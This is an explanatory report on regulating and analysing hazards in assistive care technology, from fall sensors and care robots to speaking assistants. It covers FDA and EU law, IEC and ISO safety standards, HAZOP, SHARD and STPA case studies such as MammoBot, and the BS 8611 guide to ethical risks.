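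FDA's test for low risk makes this easier because it focuses on harm that the product causes. FDA considers whether the product pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt someone without specific controls. In an example about exercise tracking, FDA accepts that inaccurate readings are a risk but concludes that, without any medical claim, the technology does not endanger users. By the same reasoning, FDA would no longer consider the missed fall once the maker stopped promising to detect falls, even if the daughter relied on the sensors just as much as before. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a law firm's commentary, also warns of ambiguities that may make the policy hard to apply.

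European law also classifies a product first by its stated purpose. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers products for monitoring or treating disease, injury or disability, and its preamble excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. The EU's guidance on medical software, which the Medical Device Coordination Group revised in 2025, still uses the maker's medical purpose as the test. A sensor that monitors a patient whose illness causes falls looks like a medical device, while one that alerts a relative to an accident may be only a household alarm.

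The wellness version is still subject to general safety law. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires assessments of consumer products to consider older people and people with disabilities, but it does not require the maker to carry out the ISO 14971 procedure or set a limit on missed falls.

### Grading a detector that learned from examples

A maker that does promise to detect falls has to show how reliably the sensors do it. The performance levels used for the robot's brake are a poor fit because they are based on dangerous failures per hour, which suits a part that wears out or breaks at random. A learned detector can misclassify a fall even when all its hardware is working, and it will tend to misclassify the same kind of fall every time. A second copy of the software would not help, because it would make the same mistake.

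A fall alarm also rarely has to respond to a fall. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades rarely used functions by how often they fail when needed. Safety integrity level 1 allows between 1 failure in 10 and 1 in 100, and level 2 allows between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Sensors that miss 1 fall in 20 would be in the range for level 1, but the grade also depends on how the maker developed and checked the whole system.

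To claim level 2, the maker would have to show that the sensors miss fewer than 1 fall in 100. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 test falls, even if the sensors caught them all, because sensors that miss exactly 1 in 100 have about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row. If they missed one, the maker would need about 470. The test falls would also have to resemble those of the woman being monitored. Testers can't ask women with dementia to fall on a bathroom floor, and young volunteers who drop onto a mat move differently.

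ISO and IEC took up the problem in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024. It divides AI technology into three classes:

- For Class I, engineers can develop and check the technology with existing safety standards.
- For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify further methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- For Class III, no suitable set of methods is known.

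The report also considers how much safety depends on the AI, from systems where it makes decisions within the safety function to systems where engineers have separated it so that it cannot affect safety. A small decision rule that an engineer can read in full might be Class I, while a large neural network that recognises falls from radar signals would be Class II at best.

One of the report's main proposals is to surround the learned part with simpler components that engineers know how to check. This works well for the robot. A learned program might detect when the woman has her balance, while an ordinary force sensor prevents the arm from letting go until her feet carry her weight. If the two give different results, the arm keeps holding her.

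The fall sensors have no equivalent safe state, since doing nothing is dangerous and calling for help every time would make the alarm useless. The nearest substitute is the 90-minute timer, which an engineer can test completely and which does not depend on recognising a fall. But the timer and the detector can fail together. Both could miss a woman who slides down slowly and then keeps trying to get up, so multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent would make the system look safer than it is.

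A technical report provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Until regulators and test houses agree on such requirements, a maker can give evidence about a learned detector's accuracy but will find it hard to obtain a grade comparable to a brake's.

### The Machinery Regulation and the robot

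European law gives legal force to the hazard method. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, repeals the Machinery Directive of 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must meet its essential health and safety requirements, and they may show that they have done so by using a harmonised standard or in another way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, and the European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request.

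The Machinery Regulation covers the woman's robot if the robot is not a medical device. It does not cover a wall sensor by itself, but it can cover a sensor or software that is a safety component of a machine, such as software that a company sells to control when the robot stops.

Several requirements go further than the old directive. Designers must consider psychological stress from interacting with a machine as well as dangerous contact. A machine that works with some autonomy may not act beyond its defined task and space. An outside body must assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That phrase clearly covers a robot that goes on learning in the woman's home. It less clearly covers a program that learned at the factory and no longer changes, although checking what that program will do is about as difficult.

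The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of duties for learned safety functions in machines. But in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly. The Commission must instead write requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, and its rules on monitoring and reporting serious incidents.

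Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, a manufacturer may rely on the harmonised standards for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that no harmonised machinery standards on AI exist yet, but that the essential requirements still apply. It is unclear how much of the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights will survive the move. The Omnibus provides for a consistent level of protection, but it describes the additions as health and safety requirements, and a robot might film the woman in her bathroom without harming her health or safety.

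### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the law for that product. It is also high-risk if it has one of the uses in a separate list, which includes recognising emotions and judging the urgency of emergency calls. The duties were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and from August 2027 for regulated products, but the Omnibus postponed both dates because the standards and national authorities were not ready.

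| System in the woman's home | Likely treatment | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Fall sensors sold as a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk as a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Assistant that infers her emotions from her voice | High-risk as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Assistant that judges how urgent her emergency call is | Possibly high-risk as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
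| Robot with a learned safety function that needs outside assessment | High-risk, with duties under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Sensors sold only to switch on lights | Probably not high-risk | None of these duties |

The third entry is doubtful because it seems to be written for emergency services, and an assistant that only dials a number when she says "help" doesn't make any judgment.

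The last entry raises the convenience question again. Under the European Union's Omnibus, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation or convenience does not count as a safety component. But if a failure of the AI would endanger health and safety, it is a safety component whatever its maker calls it. FDA's wellness policy has no such exception. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, advises providers to consider the stated purpose and also guard against realistic failures.

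But the exception may achieve little for a sensor on a wall. An AI safety component is high-risk only if the product also falls under one of the listed product laws and needs an outside assessment. A wireless sensor counts as radio equipment, which is on the list, but under the Omnibus, assessments that concern only risks such as radio interference do not count. A maker could therefore sell a convenience sensor that a family depends on without taking on any of the duties for high-risk AI.

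Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The process covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduces them in the same three steps as the safety standards. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. This duty is separate from the Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The provider of the fall sensors would have to consider how well the sensors detect falls among people as frail as the woman, and whether she can understand what the sensors do. The Act requires providers to consider such effects, but it does not require a lower error rate for vulnerable users.

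Other duties concern training data, records, accuracy and human oversight. Oversight is hard to assign in a private home. The Act gives many of the practical tasks to the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system, but excludes anyone using it for personal, non-professional purposes. A care company that runs the sensors is the deployer and must assign competent people to oversee them. If the daughter buys the sensors and watches the app herself, nobody has that duty, and more depends on what the provider built in.

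A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the European Union says the exemption covers new units of the same model. A company could therefore launch a medical fall detector in July 2028 and keep selling it for years under the old rules. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The Commission may also limit AI Act duties where other product laws, including medical device law, already give equivalent protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

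### The draft European standard for AI risk management

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, is meant to explain the AI Act's risk-management duty but is still a draft. It applies product-safety methods to all kinds of AI systems, covering intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, hazards, testing, risk control and monitoring after sale. Like ISO 14971, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. Two makers of fall sensors could therefore both follow it correctly and tolerate very different numbers of missed falls.

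The draft defines harm more broadly than ISO 14971 does. According to the text in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a retailer's page for the draft, harm includes any interference with fundamental rights, such as covert surveillance, even if the person suffers no other damage or never finds out. A bathroom camera that the woman does not know about could therefore be harmful under the draft even if it worked perfectly and nobody misused the pictures. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer would normally have to connect the camera with an injury or damage to her health.

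The draft also defines "vulnerable groups" more precisely than the AI Act does. These groups include everyone under 18 and people who cannot look after or protect themselves because of characteristics such as age or disability. Vulnerability can be temporary, for instance after a change in health. The draft allows organisations or independent experts to represent affected people, which could help when a user with dementia cannot easily explain what is troubling her.

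CEN and CENELEC sent the draft out for comment on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the expected publication date. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 September to 11 November 2026 as the German consultation period. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to save time, the European bodies decided AI Act standards could skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. Comments on the draft, including any from people who care for someone like the woman, would then have to wait for the next version.

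After the standard is published, the Commission must still cite it in the EU's Official Journal before it has legal effect. Authorities will then presume that a product made to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A related standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further ahead. It was adopted in July 2026 and takes effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so a maker of fall sensors will still need the risk-management standard to work out which hazards to look for. If the risk-management standard appears on schedule, providers of listed systems will have about eight months to apply it before their duties begin.

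## Hazard analyses of assistive robots

A hazard-based standard protects people only from hazards that someone has identified. The list in ISO 13482 is incomplete, so every manufacturer has to search for more. Researchers have published analyses of assistive robots using three systematic search methods, HAZOP, SHARD and STPA. In each method, analysts divide the robot's job into small parts and apply the same short set of prompts to every part, so the search depends less on what they happen to think of.

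### HAZOP and a robot that helps people walk

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, began in the chemical industry in the 1960s. A team takes one part of a plant at a time, writes down what should happen there, and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". If coolant should flow through a pipe, the team considers a partial blockage for "less" and backflow for "reverse". They record the causes, consequences and remedies for each realistic deviation.

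An assistive robot has no pipes, so engineers need another way to divide up its job. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) uses UML, a standard set of diagrams for describing software. One kind of diagram describes a task and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. Another shows the order of messages between person and robot. Analysts apply the guide words to each condition and message.

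Guiochet tried the method on MIRAS, a robot that helps patients stand up and walk. One condition for standing up is that the battery holds enough charge to raise the patient and seat them again. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the robot starts the lift with too little charge. It then stops partway, and the patient may fall. Analysts can find this accident by applying the guide word to an ordinary line in the specification, without having imagined it beforehand.

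The MIRAS analysis produced 16 hazards, including missed alarms and false alarms. A preliminary analysis of the same robot lists only six of the 16 and omits both alarm hazards. Perhaps people who brainstorm about a robot think of collisions and trapped fingers, and consider an alarm that fails to sound only when they examine the alarm as a separate step. If so, HAZOP with UML is especially useful for finding failures to protect. But the comparison is weak evidence that it is better in general, since a preliminary analysis is supposed to be quick. Guiochet also cautions that no single technique finds every hazard.

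### SHARD and the call for help

SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) is a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems. The usual reference is Pumfrey's (1999) doctoral thesis from the University of York, *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*. Analysts follow the flow of information through a system, using five guide words. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) adapted the guide words' definitions to services that a robot performs for a person.

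The same five words apply to the call for help in the 84-year-old woman's home. If the voice assistant detects a thud in the bathroom, it should ask whether she is all right and, unless she says she is, call her daughter and say where she is.

| Guide word | Meaning | What could go wrong with the call |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The service does not happen when she needs it | The shower drowns out the thud and her shouts, and no call goes out |
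| Commission | The service happens without a valid reason | An actor on television shouts for help, and the assistant rings the daughter at midnight |
| Early | The service happens too soon | The assistant rings before she can explain that she dropped a shampoo bottle |
| Late | The service happens too late | The assistant repeats its question for ten minutes before it rings |
| Value | The service has the wrong content | The assistant rings an old number, or says she is in the kitchen |

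For each row, the analysts record possible causes, effects, existing protection and a recommendation. The call might be late because a designer let the robot repeat its question many times to make up for poor speech recognition in a tiled room. The effect is that the person spends ten more minutes on the floor, and a sensible recommendation would be to call after 30 seconds without a clear answer.

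However, a shorter wait makes the early call more likely, since a woman who is slow to answer may need 40 seconds. SHARD helps analysts find both problems, but to choose the best delay they need data on how quickly she answers. The analysis also applies only to the design the team examined, so the table is out of date if a software update changes how long the assistant waits.

SHARD can also miss an accident in which every service works correctly. Suppose a woman falls and breaks her hip, and the assistant calls her daughter at the right time and gives the right room. The daughter assumes it has also called an ambulance, although its designers left that decision to her. She sets off on a two-hour drive while her mother lies on the floor. None of SHARD's five guide words applies to the assistant's call, because the call was correct.

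### STPA, from a loss to a testable requirement

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant to catch accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical instructions for using it. A standard example is a spacecraft whose software, according to INCOSE, the international association of systems engineers, shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), a set of training slides, traces the error to the landing legs, which vibrated as they unfolded and produced a touchdown signal. The computer treated the signal as a landing and turned off the engines. More reliable parts would not have prevented the crash, because the computer did what its designers had told it to do after touchdown.

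STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller (a person, program or organisation) gives commands and receives feedback. It chooses commands based on its process model, which is what it currently assumes about the thing it controls. The handbook divides the analysis into four steps, which the example household can illustrate.

The analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that the people involved want to avoid. The obvious one here is the woman's death or serious injury. They then identify hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough, which is closer to what ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls a hazardous situation than to what it calls a hazard. VTT, Finland's technical research centre, adds that designers must be able to eliminate or control that state. For the alarm, the main hazard is that she is on the floor, unable to get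 up, and nobody who can help knows. Reversing this hazard gives a first safety constraint, which is that someone who can help must know whenever she cannot get up.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command what and what information comes back. In the woman's home, a hub collects the sensor signals and can raise or cancel an alarm. The assistant asks her questions and passes her answers to the hub. Her daughter can ring back, drive over or call an ambulance, but she knows only what her phone shows. The diagram has no arrow for informing the daughter whether an ambulance is coming, so the analysts would find the misunderstanding that SHARD missed.

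The third step is to take each command and look for ways it could be unsafe. For the hub's command to cancel an alarm, they would find at least four:

- The hub fails to cancel after the woman has got up. Her daughter makes a wasted trip.
- The hub cancels while the woman is still on the floor.
- The hub cancels before her daughter has seen the alarm, so nobody checks her for injuries.
- The hub cancels the alarm correctly but blocks new ones for an hour, during which she falls again.

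The second is the most dangerous. In the last step, the analysts look for scenarios that could cause it. In one, the assistant asks whether she is all right, and she says, "I'm fine, dear", because she is confused or has always answered that way. The assistant recognises every word, and the hub cancels the alarm. As with the spacecraft, nothing has broken, but the controller has received a misleading signal and acted on a false process model.

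The resulting constraint is that the hub must not cancel an alarm on her word alone. To make this testable, the designer could require the hub to ring her daughter three minutes after a detected fall, whatever the woman has said, unless the sensors have registered her walking. Sitting down would not be enough, since the software can confuse it with a slow slide. Testers could have an actor lie on the floor and give 50 different reassuring answers, and the hub would have to ring every time. However, the daughter would get a needless call if the woman climbed into a chair to rest, and a woman who is fine may resent having her answer ignored.

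Finding such scenarios takes skill. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for them, partly to help new analysts, who can get stuck at this step, and to let reviewers check for gaps.

### A robot that helps people dress

Helping someone dress, like helping them stand, requires the robot to stay in contact with the person throughout. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) analysed a two-armed robot called Baxter that helps people put on jackets, surgical gowns and shoes. It identified 105 hazards using SHARD with UML diagrams for errors by the robot, and 41 using STPA for errors by the user.

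The more serious hazards involving users fell into three groups. The user could lose their balance or get tangled in the garment, someone could get in the robot's way, or the user could move suddenly, become distracted or change their mind. The researchers also used a grade called "annoyance" for delays and false alarms that cause no injury but may distract users or reduce their trust in the robot.

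One researcher carried out the analysis and another assessed what the methods had missed, which is a useful check because people are poor judges of their own omissions. The second researcher found three main weaknesses. The methods could fail to fully cover the timing of actions that the person and the robot perform together. They also did not adequately cover other people and pets. For example, the analysis included a relative who distracts the user, but not the possibility that the robot might injure the relative. Finally, the methods did not consider the user's health enough to predict long-term effects.

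For the last problem, Delgado Bellamy and colleagues suggest adding a guide word such as "periodically", so that analysts consider what happens when the robot repeats an action many times. In their example, a person who is helped too often could become dependent on the help. This could easily happen to the 84-year-old woman. If the robot takes most of her weight eight times a day, her legs may weaken over several months, even though an analyst would find nothing wrong with any single lift.

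A longer list of situations soon becomes unmanageable. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the analysts apply five guide words to each, producing 100 entries. If they also consider whether the woman is alone, with her daughter, with a grandchild or with the cat, and whether she is rested, tired or confused, they have 1,200. Engineers usually do this work by hand, so they must decide which combinations to leave out, and they need advice from clinicians and carers to choose well.

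The severity scale also needs adapting for frail users. Its top grade covers strains, sprains and incapacity, and the whole scale corresponds roughly to levels 1 to 3 of the six-level Abbreviated Injury Scale. If an 84-year-old died from a fall while dressing, which could happen, her death would get the same grade as a sprain.

### MammoBot

Stefanakos and colleagues carried out a more detailed analysis of MammoBot, a robot for supporting patients during breast X-rays. Some women with limited upper-body strength cannot hold the awkward positions that mammography requires, and radiographers cannot hold them in place during the X-ray because of the radiation. MammoBot supports the patient with two robotic arms, and force sensors and thermal cameras help it adjust. The researchers chose thermal cameras to protect patients' privacy.

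MammoBot is still a prototype. The team has tested it on a 50 kg mannequin and demonstrated it with one of its researchers as the patient. Real patients would have little chance to get used to it, since they would use it only once every three years.

The project brought together the University of York and local hospitals. A radiographer on the team helped map the existing screening procedure in a series of workshops. Radiologists, roboticists and people with lived experience of disability also contributed, and the team met representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity. The SHARD analysis combined input from radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts. The researchers do not list patients as contributors to it, although patients' representatives had helped shape the procedure it examined.

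The team drew the procedure as a diagram with eight main stages and a series of decision points. They applied SHARD's guide words throughout, except where a word made no sense for a particular decision. The paper does not give totals, but its tables contain 77 deviations. The team rated 33 of them "High", meaning they could credibly lead to harm, unsafe movement or unintended radiation.

| Guide word | Deviations | Rated "High" |
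|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18 | 7 |
| Commission | 18 | 8 |
| Early | 12 | 7 |
| Late | 14 | 2 |
| Value | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 77 | 33 |

Acting too early was much more dangerous than acting too late. The arms may hurt the patient if they move before she is ready, whereas she usually just has to wait if they move late. Ten of the 14 late deviations received the lowest rating, "Annoyance". The two rated "High" were late detection of a fault and a late response to a request to stop. Fall sensors show the opposite pattern, because a late alarm can be deadly while an early one may lead only to a phone call. Designers therefore should not apply these ratings, made for a machine that can cause harm, to one meant to report it.

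The researchers then used STPA to look for unsafe actions by people. They found 35 and rated 19 of them "High". They also found seven common errors that could happen at any stage, such as misreading a status light or trusting the automation too much. Radiographers might approve a movement without checking its safety margins, or take the X-ray before the patient was steady. Patients might move unexpectedly, misunderstand an instruction or fail to say that they were in pain. Separating the two roles helped the team choose remedies, because a clearer screen can help the radiographer, but a frightened patient with limited movement needs an easy way to stop the robot.

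The team had started with 19 requirements for the system. They tightened all 19 and added eight more. These are some of the changes:

| Original requirement | Change after the analysis |
|---|---|
| Respond to the radiographer's commands in under one second | Carry out a command only after all safety checks have passed, and apply the time limit from then |
| Help the patient hold a position to within 5 mm | Begin only when her posture has been stable for a minimum time, and pause if it becomes unstable |
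| Detect fatigue or discomfort with sensors | Also require the radiographer to check on her before every X-ray and major movement |
| Stop or pause on request | Send the request through a high-priority channel that does not depend on the screen software |
| Keep her posture accurate during X-rays | Allow an X-ray only when her posture is stable, the arms are still and she is ready |

The new requirements include a waiting period after any change of posture, fresh checks after an interruption, and more than one confirmation before a critical action. The system must also show whether the robot or the radiographer is responsible for moving to the next stage.

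Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states, without any component failing. Their examples make this plausible. A radiographer who sees an unclear signal and takes the X-ray too soon can expose a patient to unnecessary radiation even when all the equipment works.

But the methods partly determined this result. Two of SHARD's five guide words are about timing, and they account for 26 of the 77 deviations. The researchers also limited STPA to human actions, so that part of the analysis could not list a broken component as the unsafe action. Their SHARD table includes many technical causes, such as failed sensors, poor calibration and corrupted memory. The counts help designers decide where to add checks, but do not show how often each kind of hazard would injure a patient.

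The new requirements also need more work. Several call for a minimum waiting time without giving a number, so engineers cannot test them until someone chooses one. Others could create new hazards. For example, the arms must now relax automatically if the system detects discomfort. The SHARD table rates an unintended release as "High" because the patient may still be leaning on the arms, so a false reading of discomfort could make her lose her balance. The three-step method requires designers to check every measure for new hazards, but the paper does not report a second analysis of the revised requirements. The researchers treat the requirements as a starting point for testing and do not claim that they guarantee safety.

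### Testing whether the list is complete

In both the MammoBot and dressing-robot studies, the researchers used SHARD for the robot or the procedure and STPA for the people, so finding more deviations with SHARD does not make it the better method. It is fairer to compare what each method added. Of MammoBot's 27 final requirements, the researchers trace the changes or additions to SHARD alone in 13 cases, to STPA alone in seven, and to both in seven. This supports using both methods, but it gives no information about hazards that both missed.

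Two teams can estimate how many hazards they have missed by analysing the same robot separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches in the same way. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards, which suggests that it finds about half of all hazards. The total would then be about 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten are still missing.

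The estimate is probably too low if the teams have similar training, because they will tend to overlook the same things. For example, two teams of engineers might both forget the cat. It would be more informative to compare a team of engineers with one that includes home carers and people with early dementia.

Even a complete list of hazards would not prove that the analysis had reduced accidents. The MammoBot results come from expert judgement and a model of the procedure, and the robot has not yet entered clinical use. A direct test would compare injuries among users of robots designed with and without the extra analysis, but it would need more robots than any maker of a new care robot is likely to have in use. If one robot in 100 caused a serious injury each year and better analysis halved that rate, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 robots in each group for a year to have an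 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Better methods may not be enough. Osborne (2024) observes in *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice*, another York thesis, that past efforts to improve software safety practice seem to have been largely ineffective, and suggests that they may not have addressed the real obstacles. The thesis is about software safety in general, but the same could happen with assistive robots. If a company finishes its hazard analysis after ordering the parts, its engineers may be able to do little about the results except add warnings to the manual.

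### When the intended function is open-ended

All these robots have a fairly clear job. MammoBot has a fixed sequence of positions, so an analyst can say what should happen at each stage. A speaking assistant built on a general-purpose AI model can receive a much wider range of requests. The woman may ask it to ring her daughter, but she may also ask whether to take a second painkiller, what a letter from the bank means or whether to let in a man who says he has come to read the meter. An analyst using SHARD would have to define the correct service for each request before looking for deviations from it, and could never list every possible request.

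System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) may work better because it starts from losses, which are easier to list than everything the assistant might do. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) suggests that using STPA alongside existing safety tests could increase confidence in the safety of the most advanced AI models. He leaves open whether developers should adopt it. According to Mylius, developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. His worked example concerns an AI agent that a company uses for its own research but does not fully trust. He concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured search may miss.

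A practical advantage is that analysts don't need to understand how a model works inside to examine what it has access to, who checks its actions, and what happens when a check fails. Earlier case studies applied STPA to AI systems with narrow tasks. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Fixing them in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot concerned service reliability, and it is easier to see which defects mattered after the incidents have happened.

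Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the analysis, which would reduce the work for human experts. This could help with the 1,200 combinations in the dressing example. But if the same kind of model ran the assistant and analysed its hazards, it might miss the same dangers in both roles.

STPA would work well on the commands that the woman's assistant can give to other devices, which might include making phone calls, unlocking the front door and starting the robot. For the door, the analysts might identify a stranger being inside while she is alone as a hazard, and require her daughter to approve any visitor who is not on a list. A tester could check that rule even if the assistant's conversation is open-ended. If the maker later connected the assistant to her bank account, the analysts would have to add that command and repeat the analysis.

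Speech is much harder to analyse because it is a single command with unlimited content. "The assistant gives her advice that leads to injury" is a valid unsafe control action, but it covers everything from telling her to stand on a broken hip to telling her the wrong dose of a medicine. The maker could restrict the subjects the assistant discusses, for instance by having it pass every question about pain or medicines to a nurse. But the assistant would have to recognise such a question, even when she says only that her leg feels funny and she would like to get up.

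## Ethical hazard analysis in BS 8611 and in workshops

A speaking assistant can also harm someone without physically injuring her. The 84-year-old woman might come to believe that a person is talking to her, or stop ringing her friends because the assistant is always available to chat. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study that asked community groups about robots for wellbeing, found that ISO 13482 does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. This is slightly unfair, because the standard has a short sub-clause on mental stress.

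BS 8611, a guide that BSI first published in April 2016, applies the hazard method to psychological and social harm. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) describe it as almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics.

### Ethical harm, hazard and risk

BS 8611 defines ethical harm as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". According to *Pflegeroboter*, a German book on care robots, the standard's examples include stress, embarrassment, addiction, deception, humiliation and being disregarded. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm.

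BS 8611 defines risk less conventionally. Guide 51 combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In BS 8611, ethical risk is the probability of ethical harm from the "frequency and severity of exposure to a hazard", so severity describes the exposure rather than the harm. On a literal reading, a moment's embarrassment and a lasting depression would carry the same risk if they were equally likely. Most designers would surely treat the depression as worse, but the definition gives them no scale for rating how much worse it is.

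The 2016 edition contains 20 hazards and risks in four groups. The table paraphrases the list in *Pflegeroboter*.

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Societal | Loss of trust, deception, treating the robot as human, loss of privacy, lack of respect for cultural diversity, robot addiction, effects on employment |
| Application | Misuse, unsuitable new uses, dehumanisation of people, a robot trusting the wrong person, a self-learning system exceeding its remit |
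| Commercial and financial | Taking over legal responsibility and authority, employment issues, unequal access, learning by partly autonomous robots, lack of informed consent |
| Environmental | Effects of the robot itself and of its operation |

Deception and addiction appear both in this list of hazards and among the examples of harm. An analyst therefore has to decide whether a deceived person has already been harmed or has only been exposed to a possible source of harm.

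### Pairing a hazard with a check

For each hazard, BS 8611 gives the risk, a mitigation, a comment and a way to check the result. MachineBuilding.net's article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017) reproduces one complete entry. The hazard is a robot's inappropriate trust of a human, and the risk is malign or inadequate human control. The mitigation is a model of appropriate control, and the comment is that the robot should be able to reach a safe state. The checks are software verification and expert guidance.

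In the woman's flat, this could be a visitor telling the robot to fetch her handbag. The designer could have the robot take such orders only from the woman and her daughter, and a tester could check the rule with 50 strangers.

Mitigations follow the three-step method, starting with "inherently ethical design". The guide recognises that some users cannot read a manual or understand a warning. The remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, and no higher than the risk of a human operator performing the same action. That comparison works for some hazards, such as the loss of privacy when a robot helps the woman wash, which its designer can compare with the loss caused by a human carer. It does not work when she mistakes a machine for a person, because a human carer poses no equivalent risk.

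The six suggested methods of checking are user validation, software verification, expert guidance, economic and social assessment, legal assessment and compliance tests. Several of these depend on people's judgement, and the guide accepts that validating a robot's ethics could produce different outcomes with different users. By contrast, the voltage measured at the robot's dock should be the same whoever lives in the flat.

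### Guidance, not certification

The foreword to the 2016 edition rules out any claim of compliance. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, class BS 8611 as guidelines, whereas ISO 13482 sets requirements. The daughter therefore cannot look for a BS 8611 certificate when she chooses a robot. The guide also offers no way to fail a company that reads the table and decides that a little deception does no harm, even if another company redesigns its product after working through the same table.

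The 2016 foreword also states that the guide does not address "non-embodied autonomous systems". This would leave out the speaking assistant, although most of the societal hazards apply to it at least as well as to a robot with an arm.

BSI replaced the guide in March 2023. BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) says the revision updates Table 1, Clause 5 and Clause 7 to help users identify ethical risks, and makes editorial corrections. In the 2016 edition, Clause 5 contained the ethical guidelines and Clause 7 covered verification and validation. BSI's project page for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, explains that new types of robots had brought new ethical hazards and warns that the proposed mitigations may not be sufficient in every scenario. The new edition is still guidance, and BSI's summary still refers only to robots.

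### Two assessments of smart toys

Winfield and Winkle, both then at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, tried the idea on an imaginary teddy bear called RoboTed. It recognises its owner's face, tells stories, holds conversations through an online chatbot and crawls. It also has a child-minder mode that lets parents watch, listen and speak through the bear. Winfield and Winkle did the assessment themselves by asking what could go wrong, without using guide words or a panel of users.

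They found 13 hazards: two physical, five psychological, three concerning privacy and security, and three environmental. Four received the highest grade:

| Hazard | What could happen | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Child trusts the bear too much | She cannot tell whether her parents are listening | Announce child-minder mode and use the parents' own voices |
| Parents trust the bear too much | They come to rely on it to mind the child | Remove the child-minder function |
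| Weak security | Hackers gain access to the cameras and controls | Strong encryption and password protection |
| Lack of transparency | Nobody can investigate an accident | Build in a secure data logger |

Unlike most lists of ethical principles, the exercise led to specific changes. But the grades are less informative than they look, because Winfield and Winkle describe them as judgements of likelihood and the tables have no column for severity. Severity appears only in the text, where the researchers conclude that parents' reliance on the child minder is so risky that the function should be removed.

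That remedy would not suit the woman's fall sensors, because removing them would leave her without an alarm. A designer would have to keep the sensors but reduce her daughter's reliance on them, for instance by reporting how many falls they miss.

Two of the mitigations also work against each other. The chatbot should avoid phrases such as "I like you", to discourage a child from believing that the bear has feelings. One way to limit obsessive play is for the bear to announce that it needs to sleep, but a child who hears that could reasonably conclude that the bear gets tired.

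In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues repeated the exercise with a larger group and added a real toy. Purrble is a plush creature with a vibrating heartbeat that slows when a child cuddles it, which should help the child calm down too. It has no language, camera or internet connection. The paper's 11 authors came from robotics, computing, social science and other fields. Co-author Helena Webb mentions in a news item of the same name that researchers working on Purrble took part.

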